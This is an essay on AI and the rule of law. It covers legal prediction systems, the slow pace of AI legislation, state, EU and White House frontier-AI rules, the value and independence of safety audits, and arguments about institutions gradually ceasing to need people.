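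Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, for example, can depend on a dozen facts, such as who owns the tools and who sets the hours. A lawyer may only be able to tell a firm that the worker is "probably a contractor". A system that had learned from every earlier case could give the firm a nearly certain answer before it hired anyone, and give the worker the same answer free. People could then plan with the law in mind more easily, which was one of Fuller's main concerns.

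Predicting how a court will rule doesn't give the court a reason to rule that way. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to an earlier theory that law is just a prediction of what courts will do. A judge can't decide how to rule by predicting her own ruling. People could also ask a system that only predicts whether each planned action was legal, but they would never learn the rule.

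Predictions based on past cases could stop the law from changing. In 1950, a good prediction system would have predicted that American courts would let states segregate their schools, because they had allowed it for half a century. If families had accepted that prediction and not sued, the Supreme Court couldn't have ruled in their favour in 1954. Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou argue in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020) that legal categories such as "employee" change as courts apply them to new circumstances, so no complete set of answers exists for a machine to learn.

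Certainty also helps people who want to avoid the law. A tax adviser could run thousands of schemes through the system and choose one that only just passes. Legislators often write vague standards, such as bans on "abusive" arrangements, to prevent this. Alarie's idea is therefore more attractive for routine questions, where people mainly need to know the answer, than for questions where they disagree about what the law should be.

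### The speed of lawmaking

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the EU keeps to its new dates, the main duties for high-risk systems will take effect six years and eight months after the proposal. American states can act faster, but their laws may not last. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

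In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill in June 2026. They split it up because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September none of the pieces had reached a vote of the whole House, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a similar provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

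Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits from January 2028, about 18 months later. In that period, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sevenfold at the slowest of METR's three doubling times and almost seventyfold at the fastest.

Legislatures can act quickly in a crisis. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal. Legislatures can also write rules that don't need constant revision, for instance by requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities without listing the tests. A regulator can then update the details, though Fuller's requirement of stability limits how often it should, because people can't comply with rules that change before they can read them.

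### Rules for the leading developers

Three American states now have similar laws for the largest AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates when the Illinois requirements take effect.

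| Rules | Main requirements | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents to the state | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Disclosure and whistleblower duties from 1 January 2027, safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
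| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models, and assess and reduce risks from the most capable ones | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum controls by 31 January 2027 |

Two other California laws started to apply in 2026. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other concerns labels that identify AI-generated content.

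The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, test the model itself and order the maker to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum for later violations.

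The White House accord of 29 September isn't legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so the companies' audits may be hard to compare. The dates in the table come from a meeting between officials and the signatories on 3 December. The companies also "will aim to" have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

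Separately, an executive order of 2 June lets the federal government vet an advanced model's national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some test details could help an attacker and may need to stay secret. Keeping the whole framework secret is closer to Rex's hidden code, because outsiders can't tell what standard a model has met.

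The federal government's other recent moves have focused more on coordination than on new duties. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its AI cases and combat misuse of the technology, including by foreign states. The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

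Congress may change direction after Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The FRONTIER Act, the safety bill that grew out of the June draft, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force, but the full text wasn't yet available. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden so much state law that Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill.

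### What an audit is worth

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois audit checks whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company promises to run a safety test every month and does so, it can pass even if the test is useless. A company with ambitious promises is more likely to fail than one with modest ones. Because the companies' plans are public, critics can at least point out the weak ones.

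An audit is also less useful if the company can withhold evidence. Suppose one company in ten has a serious hidden problem, and an auditor with full access finds 80 per cent of such problems and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the company has a problem falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If missing evidence means the auditor finds only 30 per cent of problems, a clean audit lowers that chance only to about 7 per cent. The audit is even less useful if the company chooses what to withhold, because it is likely to hide the evidence that matters most.

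When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, METR had already seen the evidence that was withheld from the public. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and its review covered the redactions as well as the argument. This is much better than an audit in which nobody outside the company sees the evidence, but the public still has to trust the auditor.

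Trust in AI auditors depends on their independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that one person who co-wrote its November assessment was offered a job by Anthropic during the work and declined. METR has since changed its rules so that staff who receive such an offer must withdraw. Illinois will have AI companies hire their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts. In the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing.

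The June draft in Congress was stricter. Licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The EU judgment on credit scores suggests a way to handle redactions. A company could ask to keep details secret, but a court or regulator would see them and decide. Neither idea would help if auditors couldn't understand the evidence, but they could still check security logs, incident reports and whether staff had followed the rules.

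### Whether institutions would still need people

All these safeguards depend on governments wanting to keep them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that ignores its citizens may face strikes, unpaid taxes or troops who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, produces the revenue and provides security, citizens lose much of this influence even if they can still vote.

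People could lose influence this way without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming far more capable. A ministry might adopt AI because it is cheaper, and a company might do so because its rivals have. Companies that no longer depend on workers could then use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws would make it easier to replace more workers. People might object, but the institutions they used to do so would depend on them less each year.

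Some states that depend on oil revenue give the argument modest support, since rulers who don't need to tax their citizens often give them little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it stayed one, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

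Institutions also serve people they don't need. Governments pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never work, and few voters would want them to stop. This shows that moral beliefs matter as well as bargaining power, but they might not be enough without it, because the people who now insist on such care are voters, workers and relatives whom governments can't ignore.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, new governments or bans on data centres long before people became powerless. The November elections suggest that voters are already paying attention. This argument is strongest if people notice they are losing power while companies still need their labour and governments still need their taxes.

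Others reply that people could use AI to defend themselves. A tenants' group that cannot afford lawyers might have an AI system read every planning document and draft the group's objections. This would help only if the system was about as good as the developer's and served the tenants' interests. The planning office would also need to remain obliged to answer objections with reasons, and a court would have to be willing to overturn a decision that gave none.
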